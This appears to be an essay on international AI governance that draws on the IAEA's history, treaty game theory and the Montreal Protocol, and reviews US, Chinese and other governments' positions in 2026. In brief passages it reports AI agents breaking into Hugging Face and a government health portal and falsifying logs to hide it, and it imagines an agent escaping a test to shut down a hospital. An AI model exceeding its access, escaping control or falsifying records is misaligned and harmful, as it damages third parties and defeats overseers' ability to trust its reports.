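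The Soviet Union refused the authority proposed in 1946 but was among the first to ratify the one accepted in 1957, so a refusal need not be permanent. It joined, however, because the new body no longer required it to give up anything it wanted to keep. Later steps increased the obligations of states without nuclear weapons but did not bring in India, Israel or Pakistan. Chesterman quotes the Agency's own history, which describes the Agency as "essentially irrelevant" to the nuclear arms race during the Cold War. An AI authority that followed the same path could gain many members without ever constraining the United States or China.

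Iran is the hardest test of whether states keep to a renegotiated agreement. As Wasil and colleagues recount, an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear work there in 2002. The Agency inspected, found violations and reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its programme and admit far more inspectors in return for sanctions relief. The Agency was still confirming Iran's compliance when the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The inspectors had no power to hold a government to the agreement if it wanted better terms. Iran then began to exceed the limits, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

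Nuclear governance also developed slowly. Thirteen years passed between the Statute's entry into force and that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and another 27 before the Additional Protocol. Shocks can produce agreement much faster. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it entered into force a month later. But that convention only obliges states to report an accident, which is a small commitment. AI changes too quickly to wait forty years, and a fast agreement with weak obligations may not help much.

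Nuclear weapons spread less than Kennedy had forecast, and the slow approach, including inspection, probably helped. AI Safety Fundamentals reports that nine states had nuclear weapons in 2023, and that only three of them had acquired them since 1970. South Africa gave up its weapons, as did three states that inherited Soviet ones. The treaty was not the only reason, because American alliances also gave countries such as Japan less reason to want a bomb, and exporters refused to sell sensitive equipment.

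### What writers on AI conclude

Chesterman would copy the bargain of 1957. He imagines an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that helps states to benefit from AI while holding them to a few red lines, chiefly against weapons without meaningful human control and systems that nobody could contain. He admires the IAEA's clear and limited remit and the fact that a board runs it rather than the full membership. He thinks fewer states would accept stricter international laws or join stronger institutions. He also notes that the IAEA had only about 2,500 staff in 2021, less than a quarter as many as Tokyo's fire department, and doubts that the conditions that favoured it exist today.

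One of those conditions was that governments owned the technology and could offer it as a reward. The historical study in AI Safety Fundamentals lists this first among the differences from AI, which private companies develop and already sell around the world. An AI agency would therefore have less to offer, though it might still provide advanced chips, which are scarce and which governments already withhold from some buyers. The study's deeper objection is that once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, so the nuclear powers could accept some restraint. Nobody has identified a comparable point for AI, and the leading states may never feel they have enough.

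Wasil and colleagues agree with Chesterman on sharing benefits and suggest that an AI body will have to recognise the leading AI powers, as the IAEA's Board recognises the leading nuclear powers. They put more weight on verification, which they call essential. They cite as a warning the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme that defectors later exposed.

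Paul Scharre, a former American defence official and the author of *Army of None*, counts the ban on biological weapons among the more successful ones. He argues that states mostly keep to a ban because they fear retaliation in kind, and that simple, total bans last better than limits of degree. Neither side in Europe used poison gas against the other on the battlefield during the Second World War, although there were no inspectors to stop them. Wasil and colleagues have the better case on whether an AI agreement needs inspection. An army attacked with gas knows it at once and can reply, but a government might not learn of a rival's secret training run until the model was finished. Scharre's point about simplicity is harder to answer, because a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a matter of degree and the parties would have to keep changing it.

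## Why states join or stay out of agreements

The Soviet Union joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 because membership required it to give up little. A strong AI authority would require the leading states to give up a great deal, and the case for one assumes that they would still gain more by joining than by staying out. Economists have studied this choice most closely for environmental treaties, because every country benefits from cleaner air whether or not it helped to clean it.

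### A model of agreements that nobody enforces

No court or police force can make a government keep a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) therefore asks which agreements would last if every state were free to stay out or leave. He treats an agreement as stable when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

In an invented example, a hundred identical states share a problem such as pollution. A state that acts gives up 3.5 units of welfare, and its action gives every state, including itself, 1 unit. A state acting alone would lose 2.5 units, so without an agreement no state acts. If all hundred acted, each would receive 100 units and give up 3.5, a net gain of 96.5.

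Suppose the states in an agreement do whatever is best for the members as a group. With three members, each member's action would cost 3.5 and give the group a benefit of only 3, so none of them act. With four members, each action gives the group a benefit of 4, so all four act.

| States in the agreement | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
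| 99 | 95.5 | 99 |
| 100 | 96.5 | no outsiders |

If one of the four members left, the other three would stop acting and its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0, so none leaves. A fifth state stays out because the four will act whether or not it joins. It gets 4 as an outsider without acting, and would get only 1.5 as a member. The stable agreement therefore has four members, and the hundred states together gain 386 out of a possible 9,650.

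Barrett's own version lets states choose how much to do. In an account of the model published by the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, ten identical countries decide how far to cut pollution, and each further cut costs more than the last. Three of them sign. Their agreement raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. Members cut more when a country joins and less when one leaves, so they reward joining and punish leaving by pursuing their own interests. But when there are many countries, one departure makes little difference to the rest, so they have no reason to respond strongly. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, anywhere from none to all of the countries sign. When many countries share the problem, however, a large agreement forms only where cooperation would gain them little.

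States deal with one another for decades, so they can later punish a state that cheats. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, accepts that patient states could in theory sustain any agreement this way, but only if they could never renegotiate. Victims who stop cooperating to punish a cheat also hurt themselves, and would often do better to forgive it and start again. A state that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. Once renegotiation is possible, three or more states may be unable to sustain full cooperation, although two still can. This matters for AI because there may be only two pivotal states at first.

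### Penalties and thresholds

Now suppose that states outside the agreement pay a penalty. Joining costs a state 3.5, but it gets back 1 from its own action, so it joins if the penalty exceeds the net cost of 2.5. This is true however many other states have joined. A reliable penalty of 2.6 would therefore bring in every state, and none would have to pay it.

If the penalty is lost trade, however, its size depends on how many states have already joined. Suppose an outsider loses 0.05 for each member that refuses to trade with it. With fifty members, the loss is exactly 2.5, and once a fifty-first joins, every remaining state does better by joining too. With fewer than fifty members, outsiders prefer to stay out. Barrett describes the same pattern in treaties that use trade sanctions, where each state wants to join if enough others do.

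Sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, so members are less likely to carry out harsher penalties, even though more tempting violations call for them. Barrett calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains. He also argues that the main difficulty is keeping states in an agreement, and that getting them to comply adds very little to it. The worst a member can do is behave as if it had never joined. If the others have a credible penalty for that, they can deter smaller violations with smaller penalties.

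A minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty takes effect only after a set number of states have ratified it, can help the treaty past the tipping point. With a threshold of 51 in the example, a government that ratifies early loses nothing until the penalty is large enough to draw in the rest. A threshold of all hundred would need no penalty, because if one state refused, nobody would act and it would gain nothing, whereas by ratifying it would gain 96.5.

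But the other 99 states might not keep to the clause, because they could still gain 95.5 each by dropping it and going ahead without the last state. If the last state expects them to do so, it can stay out and gain 99. If it expects them to keep to the clause, it can demand something in return for ratifying, such as money, an exemption or a permanent veto, because the others would lose more than 9,500 in total if it refused, while it would lose only 96.5.

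Drafters can weaken holdouts by setting a lower ratification threshold, so that no single state is indispensable. The founders of the IAEA did this when they required ratification by any three of five named powers. A lower threshold works less well against a pivotal state, which can make the treaty useless by staying out even if it cannot legally block it.

### Why a good record of compliance can mislead

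Governments comply with most of the treaties they join, and few treaties threaten penalties. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, among others, infer that penalties matter little. In their view, a government that breaks a treaty has usually found the text unclear or lacked the means to carry it out, so the other parties should offer help and talk the problem through.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that governments choose which promises to make. They compare governments to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. Governments can likewise keep a nearly perfect record by joining agreements that lack depth, meaning that they require little more than governments would have done anyway.

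Deeper agreements can be harder to enforce. In one example, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to deter both from cheating. With deeper cuts, the reward for cheating grows faster than the value of the treaty, so the threat has to grow too. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

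The history of arms control largely fits the pattern that agreements need more enforcement when they require more restraint. An American-Soviet agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers and let both sides add missiles on submarines. Its successor would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Neither agreement needed much enforcement, since neither required much restraint. The Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, required far more, and American, Japanese and Italian warships all exceeded their permitted or announced sizes. In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they made the rules more demanding. A country that lost a case could block the ruling under the earlier trade system, but the World Trade Organization adopts a ruling unless every member objects.

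This evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without a treaty. Downs and colleagues admit that the arms treaties signed at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. They suspect these treaties mostly reflected political change in Moscow, which would have reduced the arsenals anyway.

In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested whether more demanding treaties attract fewer members. They counted how many states had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties by 2006, allowing for each treaty's subject and how long it had been open. Treaties with numerical targets had 30 per cent fewer ratifications than comparable treaties without them. Provisions for monitoring or enforcement made no measurable difference,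 and treaties with procedures for settling disputes had 29 per cent more ratifications. Treaties that offered help to all members had 79 per cent more, and those that reserved help for developing countries had more than seven times as many.

Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators do not always have to weaken a treaty to get states to join. They concede that the monitoring and enforcement in their sample may have been too weak to deter states from joining, and that governments may never negotiate treaties on the hardest problems. The very large figure for developing countries also needs caution, because negotiators who want every country to join are more likely to offer those countries help.

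Two of the same researchers, Spilker and Koubi (2016), reached a less encouraging result with a different method. *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles* examined 162 countries' decisions on 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. It classified treaties as "hard" or "soft" based on whether they had precise obligations, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for disputes. Countries were less likely to ratify the hard ones. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Bernauer and colleagues also found that numerical targets deter states, and a single hard-or-soft label cannot separate the effect of targets from the effect of monitoring.

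The two studies suggest that a precise limit on training compute would keep some states out of an AI treaty, and that offering help would attract poorer ones. They are a poor guide to whether a pivotal state would accept an AI authority. Bernauer and colleagues count each ratification equally, whether it comes from a small island or a superpower. Environmental agreements also don't involve inspections of military data centres, which an AI authority might require.

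States may also do better with a shallower agreement. In the example of a hundred states, suppose that a half-measure costs the state that takes it 0.7 and brings every state 0.5. Joining then has a net cost of only 0.2, so a penalty of 0.3 for staying out brings in everyone. Each state gains 49.3, compared with 0.5 for each of the four members of the deep agreement. Using a more elaborate model, *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave states better off than narrow, deep and lasting ones, and that membership can grow from a small start. Both results assume that half the effort produces a good part of the benefit, which may not be true of a limit meant to prevent one dangerous model.

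### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest evidence that a treaty can both demand a lot and include almost every country. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects the earth from ultraviolet light. These are chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated it and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

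The parties to the Montreal Protocol banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. They also threatened to restrict products made with those chemicals, but never needed to. In Barrett's account, other countries believed the threat because the parties had their own reasons to act on it. If a factory could close in one country, reopen in a non-party and keep selling to its old customers, the parties would bear the costs of the treaty while the ozone layer gained little. Economists call this shift in production leakage. It weakens action by a single country, but it also gives the members of an agreement a selfish reason to stop trading with outsiders. When Russia later threatened to break its obligations, the parties signaled that they would restrict its trade, and this worked.

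Poorer countries had used few ozone-depleting chemicals and contributed little to the damage. The parties to the Montreal Protocol set up a fund through which industrial countries paid poorer ones to switch to alternatives. In Barrett's view, the payments mainly shifted the difficulty to the rich countries, which had to keep paying as well as cut their own emissions. Making sure that they paid became the harder part. The payments also helped make it fair to threaten poor countries with sanctions. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance*, attribute the treaty's success partly to fairness, accountability and the flexibility that let the parties tighten its limits later.

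In 1996 Downs and colleagues doubted that the Montreal Protocol had required countries to do much more than they would have done anyway. Most of the cuts made by then had come before ratification, and Barrett himself had written in 1994 that the treaty might not have produced much more benefit than countries would have achieved without it. This doubt is reasonable for the richest countries in the early years, but both papers came too early to take account of the worldwide phase-out, which is hard to explain by what poorer countries would have done without help.

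Ozone depletion was also unusually easy to solve. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that industry had reasonable substitutes for CFCs, that scientists agreed on the cause, and that the public understood the risk of skin cancer. For most countries the expected benefits exceeded the costs, and some influential states had reason to act even if others did not. In the example of a hundred states, this is like cutting the cost of acting from 3.5 to below 1 for the biggest polluters. They would then act without a treaty, and the treaty would serve to bring in the others.

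### Unequal states and a single dangerous outsider

In Barrett's simplest model all states are identical, but an AI agreement would at first depend on a handful of governments, perhaps only two. The model's pessimistic result about large numbers of states is therefore less relevant for now. FAO's account also suggests that differences between countries can help an agreement to form, since those with the most to gain will join first. The pessimistic result will become more relevant as training gets cheaper and an agreement comes to depend on more states.

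Staying out of an AI agreement could also be worth far more than staying out of a pollution agreement. In the example, staying out saves a state 2.5, however many others join. A state that keeps training frontier models while its rivals stop may also gain customers and weapons that they lack. If that advantage is worth 20, the penalty for staying out has to exceed 22.5 to make joining worthwhile. The advantage probably grows as more rivals stop, which would make a more successful agreement more tempting to leave.

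One country outside an AI agreement can do far more damage than one outside a pollution agreement. If 99 out of 100 countries stop polluting, they solve almost the whole problem. But if the danger is a model that nobody can control, one remaining developer may be enough to build it, and everyone else's restraint only delays that.

Suppose, for example, that two states are both pivotal. Each loses 3.5 by stopping. If both stop, each gains 10 in safety, but if either carries on, neither gains any. Free riding in the usual sense is no longer possible, because a state that carries on can't benefit from the other's decision to stop by becoming safer. But each state may fear stopping alone, since it would lose 3.5 and be no safer. If a state gains an advantage worth 4 by carrying on while its rival stops, stopping is the better choice only if it puts the chance that its rival will stop above about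 58 per cent. If the advantage is worth more than 6.5, stopping is never the better choice, even if the state is certain that its rival will stop.

Inspection can help when distrust keeps governments out of an agreement, because it gives each more confidence in the other. It cannot help much when a government wants the advantage of advanced AI more than it fears the danger. A government's choice therefore depends mainly on what it believes about its own models. If it expects to keep control of a very powerful system, it will see mainly the advantage. If it thinks its own laboratories could cause a catastrophe, it has a reason to stop whatever its rival does, much as some countries had reason to give up CFCs even if others did not.

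Trade penalties carry over only partly to AI. A company facing a strict licence rule could move its training to a country outside the treaty, so members would have a selfish reason to stop advanced chips from going there. The same kind of leakage made the Montreal Protocol's trade threat believable. But restricting chips, like the trade penalties that Trager and colleagues proposed, works only if the leading suppliers have already joined.

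Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, worried that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty would lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases. AI negotiators could similarly handle incident reports and chip tracking separately from limits on training. A dispute over the limits would then not delay agreement on the other two, although those measures would not stop a dangerous training run.

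Barrett's claim that a treaty that keeps states from leaving also keeps them from violating it applies poorly to AI, because it assumes that other members notice violations. A state that leaves an AI treaty has to announce it and face the penalty, but one that stays in and trains a model at a hidden site may face no penalty. Secret cheating can therefore be more attractive than leaving, so an authority needs strong inspection even if no member wants to withdraw.

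Barrett's basic condition still holds. Because nobody can force a pivotal state to stay in an agreement, membership must remain better for that state than leaving for as long as the agreement is meant to last. This is harder to achieve than making membership beneficial on the day the state signs.

### Rewards for joining

Penalties may not work on a state that others depend on, so writers on AI have also looked at rewards. Wasil and colleagues point out that the body policing the chemical weapons ban helps its members with peaceful chemistry, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. They suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications of the technology with its members.

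Access to chips would be a more valuable reward. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute normally reserves AI chip sales for its parties. *Earth stewardship* describes the economist William Nordhaus's similar idea for climate policy, in which members give one another trade benefits that outsiders cannot get. Access to chips would attract a government that cannot buy enough of them but would offer little to one whose companies already design or make them.

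An authority that ran a joint laboratory or charged for licences could also pay part of the income to every member, including those with no AI industry. The leading states would then probably pay in more than they received, and would want something else in return, such as security or more votes.

A third possible reward is safety technology, such as methods for testing a model or keeping it under control. Bernauer and colleagues cite Barrett's argument that sharing the results of joint research only with members gives other states a reason to ratify. With AI safety, however, a threat to withhold the results is hard to believe. If an outsider is going to build a powerful model anyway, everyone, including the members, is safer if the outsider has the best methods of control.

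The timing of a reward also matters. According to earlier work cited in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, a treaty must make it worthwhile for states to ratify it with deep commitments, stay in, and comply. A single delivery of chips rewards only ratification, because a state can keep the chips and leave. Yearly payments give it a reason to stay and comply.

The main objection is that rewards spread the dangerous capability. Chips supplied for medical research can also train other models, and engineers who learn to run a large data centre gain much of the skill needed to build a frontier system. The American consultants of 1946 saw the same problem with nuclear energy. An AI treaty with generous rewards might therefore create new pivotal states, each able to undermine it.

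An authority can share the benefits of advanced AI without handing over the means of producing them. It can give money, which recipients cannot use to train models unless they can buy chips. A hospital can use a model over the internet without holding a copy, and the operator can refuse dangerous requests or end the service. Chips can stay in declared data centres that are open to inspection and preferably outside the country that uses them.

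Money and remote access are safer rewards to offer members than chips on their own soil, because a government could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. But remote access leaves the recipient dependent on whoever runs the service. A government that expects to quarrel with the supplier will value it much less than chips of its own, so the safest rewards may be too weak to win over the states that most need persuading. Forcing companies to hand over their technology would please those states more, but a similar duty in the seabed treaty of 1982 helped to drive industrial countries away.

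## What the United States, China and other governments gain or lose by joining

Trade penalties and offers of chips would affect each government differently. The United States has the leading AI companies and great influence over who can buy advanced chips. China has strong companies but cannot buy the best American chips. Most other countries have no frontier AI companies, and their citizens use foreign models. By late November 2026, all these governments had said and done enough about international control to show roughly what each would gain or lose from an AI authority.

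### The United States

If the United States stays out of an authority, its companies can keep training larger models without foreign approval, and its government can slow China by itself. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne (2026). The restrictions extended to data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. An authority that controlled chips would also slow China, but the United States would have to accept limits on its own companies and share the decisions with others. Acting alone gives it this one benefit of an agreement while it gives up much less.

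Its stated position fits that interest. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Trump took the same position on 19 November 2026 at the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. He opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

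Trump had given his reasons in September, after Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that the United States led by a year or more, that China wanted to stop American progress, and that the United States would not slow down.

The country that leads in AI has more to lose from mutual inspections than the country that follows. Under the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be on site to approve a large training run. If American methods are a year ahead, the Chinese inspector in California will learn more than the American inspector in China. Rules against removing data reduce the loss, but an expert can remember an idea. Verification methods that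 reveal less, such as measuring a data centre's power use, should therefore matter more to the United States than to China.

Whether a limit on training would favour China depends on its design. Suppose American companies can train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and Chinese companies with 10²⁶. A cap at 10²⁶ would remove the whole American advantage in scale and would not constrain China at first. A cap at 10²⁷ would stop American companies from scaling further while Chinese companies caught up. If both governments instead halted all new frontier training, the American lead would last about as long as the halt. A government that cares most about its lead should therefore prefer a halt to a cap, provided it can verify that the other side has stopped. Trump has ruled out any slowdown, so the distinction has not yet mattered.

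Trump's government also distrusts international bodies in general. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. A better-designed AI authority might address his worry about secrets, but it would not satisfy a government that dislikes being bound by international agreements.

Even so, the United States has accepted some international arrangements on AI, though it rejects any body that could make decisions for it. It belongs to APEC, whose leaders approved an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030, according to MLex's *APEC leaders approve South Korea-proposed AI Initiative*. It has also made several agreements with China.

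Accidents put some pressure on Washington to accept more international governance. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. They tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. American systems can therefore harm other governments, whose own systems could also harm the United States.

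The pressure from voters is less clear. Trump's Republican Party lost ground in the November midterm elections, but that is weak evidence that voters want AI rules. The result did not change what Trump said about global regulation two weeks later. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thought Trump could benefit at home from a deal on farm exports, particularly in agricultural states.

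### China

China would be in a weaker position outside an international AI body than the United States would. Its companies can keep training models, but the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy is the H200, which is second-tier and requires an American licence. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

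If Bessent is right about the orders, access to chips may be a weaker reward for joining an authority than many writers assume. A government that turns down chips it could buy now, to depend less on foreigners, will hesitate to depend on an authority for them. But an authority could offer better chips than the H200, and China clearly still wants access to American hardware. Its foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rules of 16 November, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper.

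Membership could also bring China limits on American companies and formal equality with the United States. In return, China would have to admit inspectors and might have to give up its chance of overtaking the United States. A cap set above the level its companies had reached would suit it better than a halt that left it permanently behind.

Xi has asked for international rules much more openly than Trump. In July 2026 he called for shared rules and technical standards, and at Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control. China also proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel. Governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

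Reports of the ceremony put the number of signatories at 29, including China. The Russian state news agency РИА Новости lists Russia, China and 27 others in *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026). Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among them. The European signatories were Russia, Belarus and Serbia, and the Latin American ones were Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total had reached 38 by November.

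China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to the decision printed in 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The Foreign Ministry said China was the first country to ratify. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). These later steps suggest that signing did not bind the signatories, although Chinese reports call them all founding members.

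The date the agreement takes effect is less certain. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November 2026 as the date of entry into force. But it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so the site may have confused the two.

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has a treaty and a headquarters, but its published functions are modest. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists its main functions as harmonising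 technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. Клерк.ру also lists shared research, education and help with using AI in industry and medicine.

Neither list includes a power to inspect a data centre, license a model or stop a training run, so the organisation appears to combine a standards body with a development agency rather than act as an AI regulator. Its limited powers help explain why China could ratify in under four months. The ministry's summary does not set out how members vote or how they can amend the agreement. Those rules will determine how far China can steer the organisation and whether members could later give it stronger powers.

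Chinese officials say they founded the World AI Cooperation Organization for poorer countries. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper 经济日报, argues that AI governance is fragmented and lags behind the technology, and that developing countries have far too little say in it. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised to concentrate on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the project some support, telling the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, as reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

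Sceptics see the new organisation as an attempt to make Chinese influence permanent. Formosa Deportiva's *29 Naciones se unen a la Organización de Cooperación Mundial en IA*, on an Argentine news site, describes the launch that way and connects it with China's promotion of cheap open-source models in developing countries. The site is minor, but the suspicion is reasonable. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps its treaty documents. If members adopt technical standards that suit Chinese models, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to them.

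The generous and the sceptical readings can both be true. In the 1950s the United States offered other countries help with nuclear energy, which gave it influence over their programmes. An African government that gets useful training from Shanghai may not mind that China also benefits.

The organisation has no American member and no evident power to limit training, so it cannot slow any American company. Trump's explanation, that China wants to stop American progress, therefore does not explain the organisation well. His suspicion makes more sense as a response to Xi's appeals for coordination between the two countries, though the Chinese accounts of those appeals contain no proposal to limit training either.

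China asks for global governance, but the organisation it built puts no visible restraint on Chinese companies. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reports that leaders of that regional bloc, which includes China and Russia, have described AI cooperation as voluntary and respectful of national sovereignty. That would be hard to reconcile with foreign inspections at 24 hours' notice. As long as the United States refuses global rules, China can ask for them without having to show that it would accept inspection. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1946, when it proposed a ban on atomic weapons, which only the United States had.

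### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

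Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government must first require its large AI companies to report serious incidents domestically. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and appoint technical staff to handle the notifications. He thought one likely trigger for a notification would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

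Suppose an agent escapes from an American company's test and shuts down a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese officials see an attack from American computers. They may decide not to retaliate if Washington quickly explains that it was an accident, but this requires the company to have told American officials and the Chinese to believe them. The company's records may not settle the matter, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify their own records. Somebody would have to examine the evidence, so even a hotline would need a small amount of verification.

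The channel would help less with deliberate attacks, which Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, distinguishes from accidents during research. A government that had ordered an attack would have good reason to use the channel to call it an accident. Each side would also have to reveal something about its systems to make its explanation convincing, and Triolo expected the channel to last only if both could protect such information.

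Other specialists had low expectations. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was a conversation about how each side sees the risks.

VOA expected the dialogue to meet in November, during or near the Shenzhen summit, but it is unclear whether it did. The leaders discussed AI at the summit on 19 November, but neither the American nor the Chinese account of their talk, as AsiaOne and EconoTimes reported them, mentions a separate session of the dialogue.

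Bessent reported the most definite result. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. The agreement extends an understanding of November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is sensible and probably requires both countries to give up little, because few generals want a machine to start a war without their approval. Bessent said that it had nothing to do with competition. No inspector checks compliance, and both countries remain free to train whatever AI they like.

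Trump went further in an NBC interview, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance. He reportedly said the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The Chinese ministry's account does not confirm this. It records Trump calling for cooperation on AI but, as EconoTimes points out, describes no agreed safety mechanism. Trump's words are therefore better evidence of interest in the subject than of a deal.

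The two leaders planned to meet again in mid-December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. The main issues left unresolved at Shenzhen were tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. Each government can trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs or chips, so such a meeting could produce an AI agreement sooner than specialists expect, but a trade dispute could also end that agreement.

### The other governments

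Most governments would give up much less than the United States or China by joining an authority. If the authority limits frontier training, a country without a frontier company loses only the better models it might have bought. If that country stays out, or if no authority exists, it lives with risks that American and Chinese companies create and chip rules that the United States writes, while as a member it would have at least a vote.

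This interest motivated the call that the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists among the signatories the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Spain and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

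The institution that the United Nations has been asked to explore would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a defined capability threshold. It would have less power than most of the authorities researchers have proposed, because meeting would not oblige any government to stop development. Unlike a threshold of training compute, a capability threshold gives no warning before training starts, so governments might not meet until the dangerous model already existed.

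The call creates no agency and sets no figures. Guterres welcomed it and asked member states to build on their existing mechanisms. Governments would still have to negotiate any institution, and the United States and China could choose whether to join the negotiations.

Britain and France did not sign the Nordic call either, although both have taken part in international work on AI. President Macron held his own meeting in Paris in November, so his absence is weak evidence of whether France would join an authority. But it shows that governments that broadly agree on the danger are still dividing their efforts between rival initiatives.

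At least three countries (South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan) joined China's organisation in July and supported the Nordic call in September. They can expect training and technology from China's organisation and some control over dangerous models from the Nordic call, and neither requires them to reject the other. If a future authority wanted members from both groups, such countries would be useful go-betweens.

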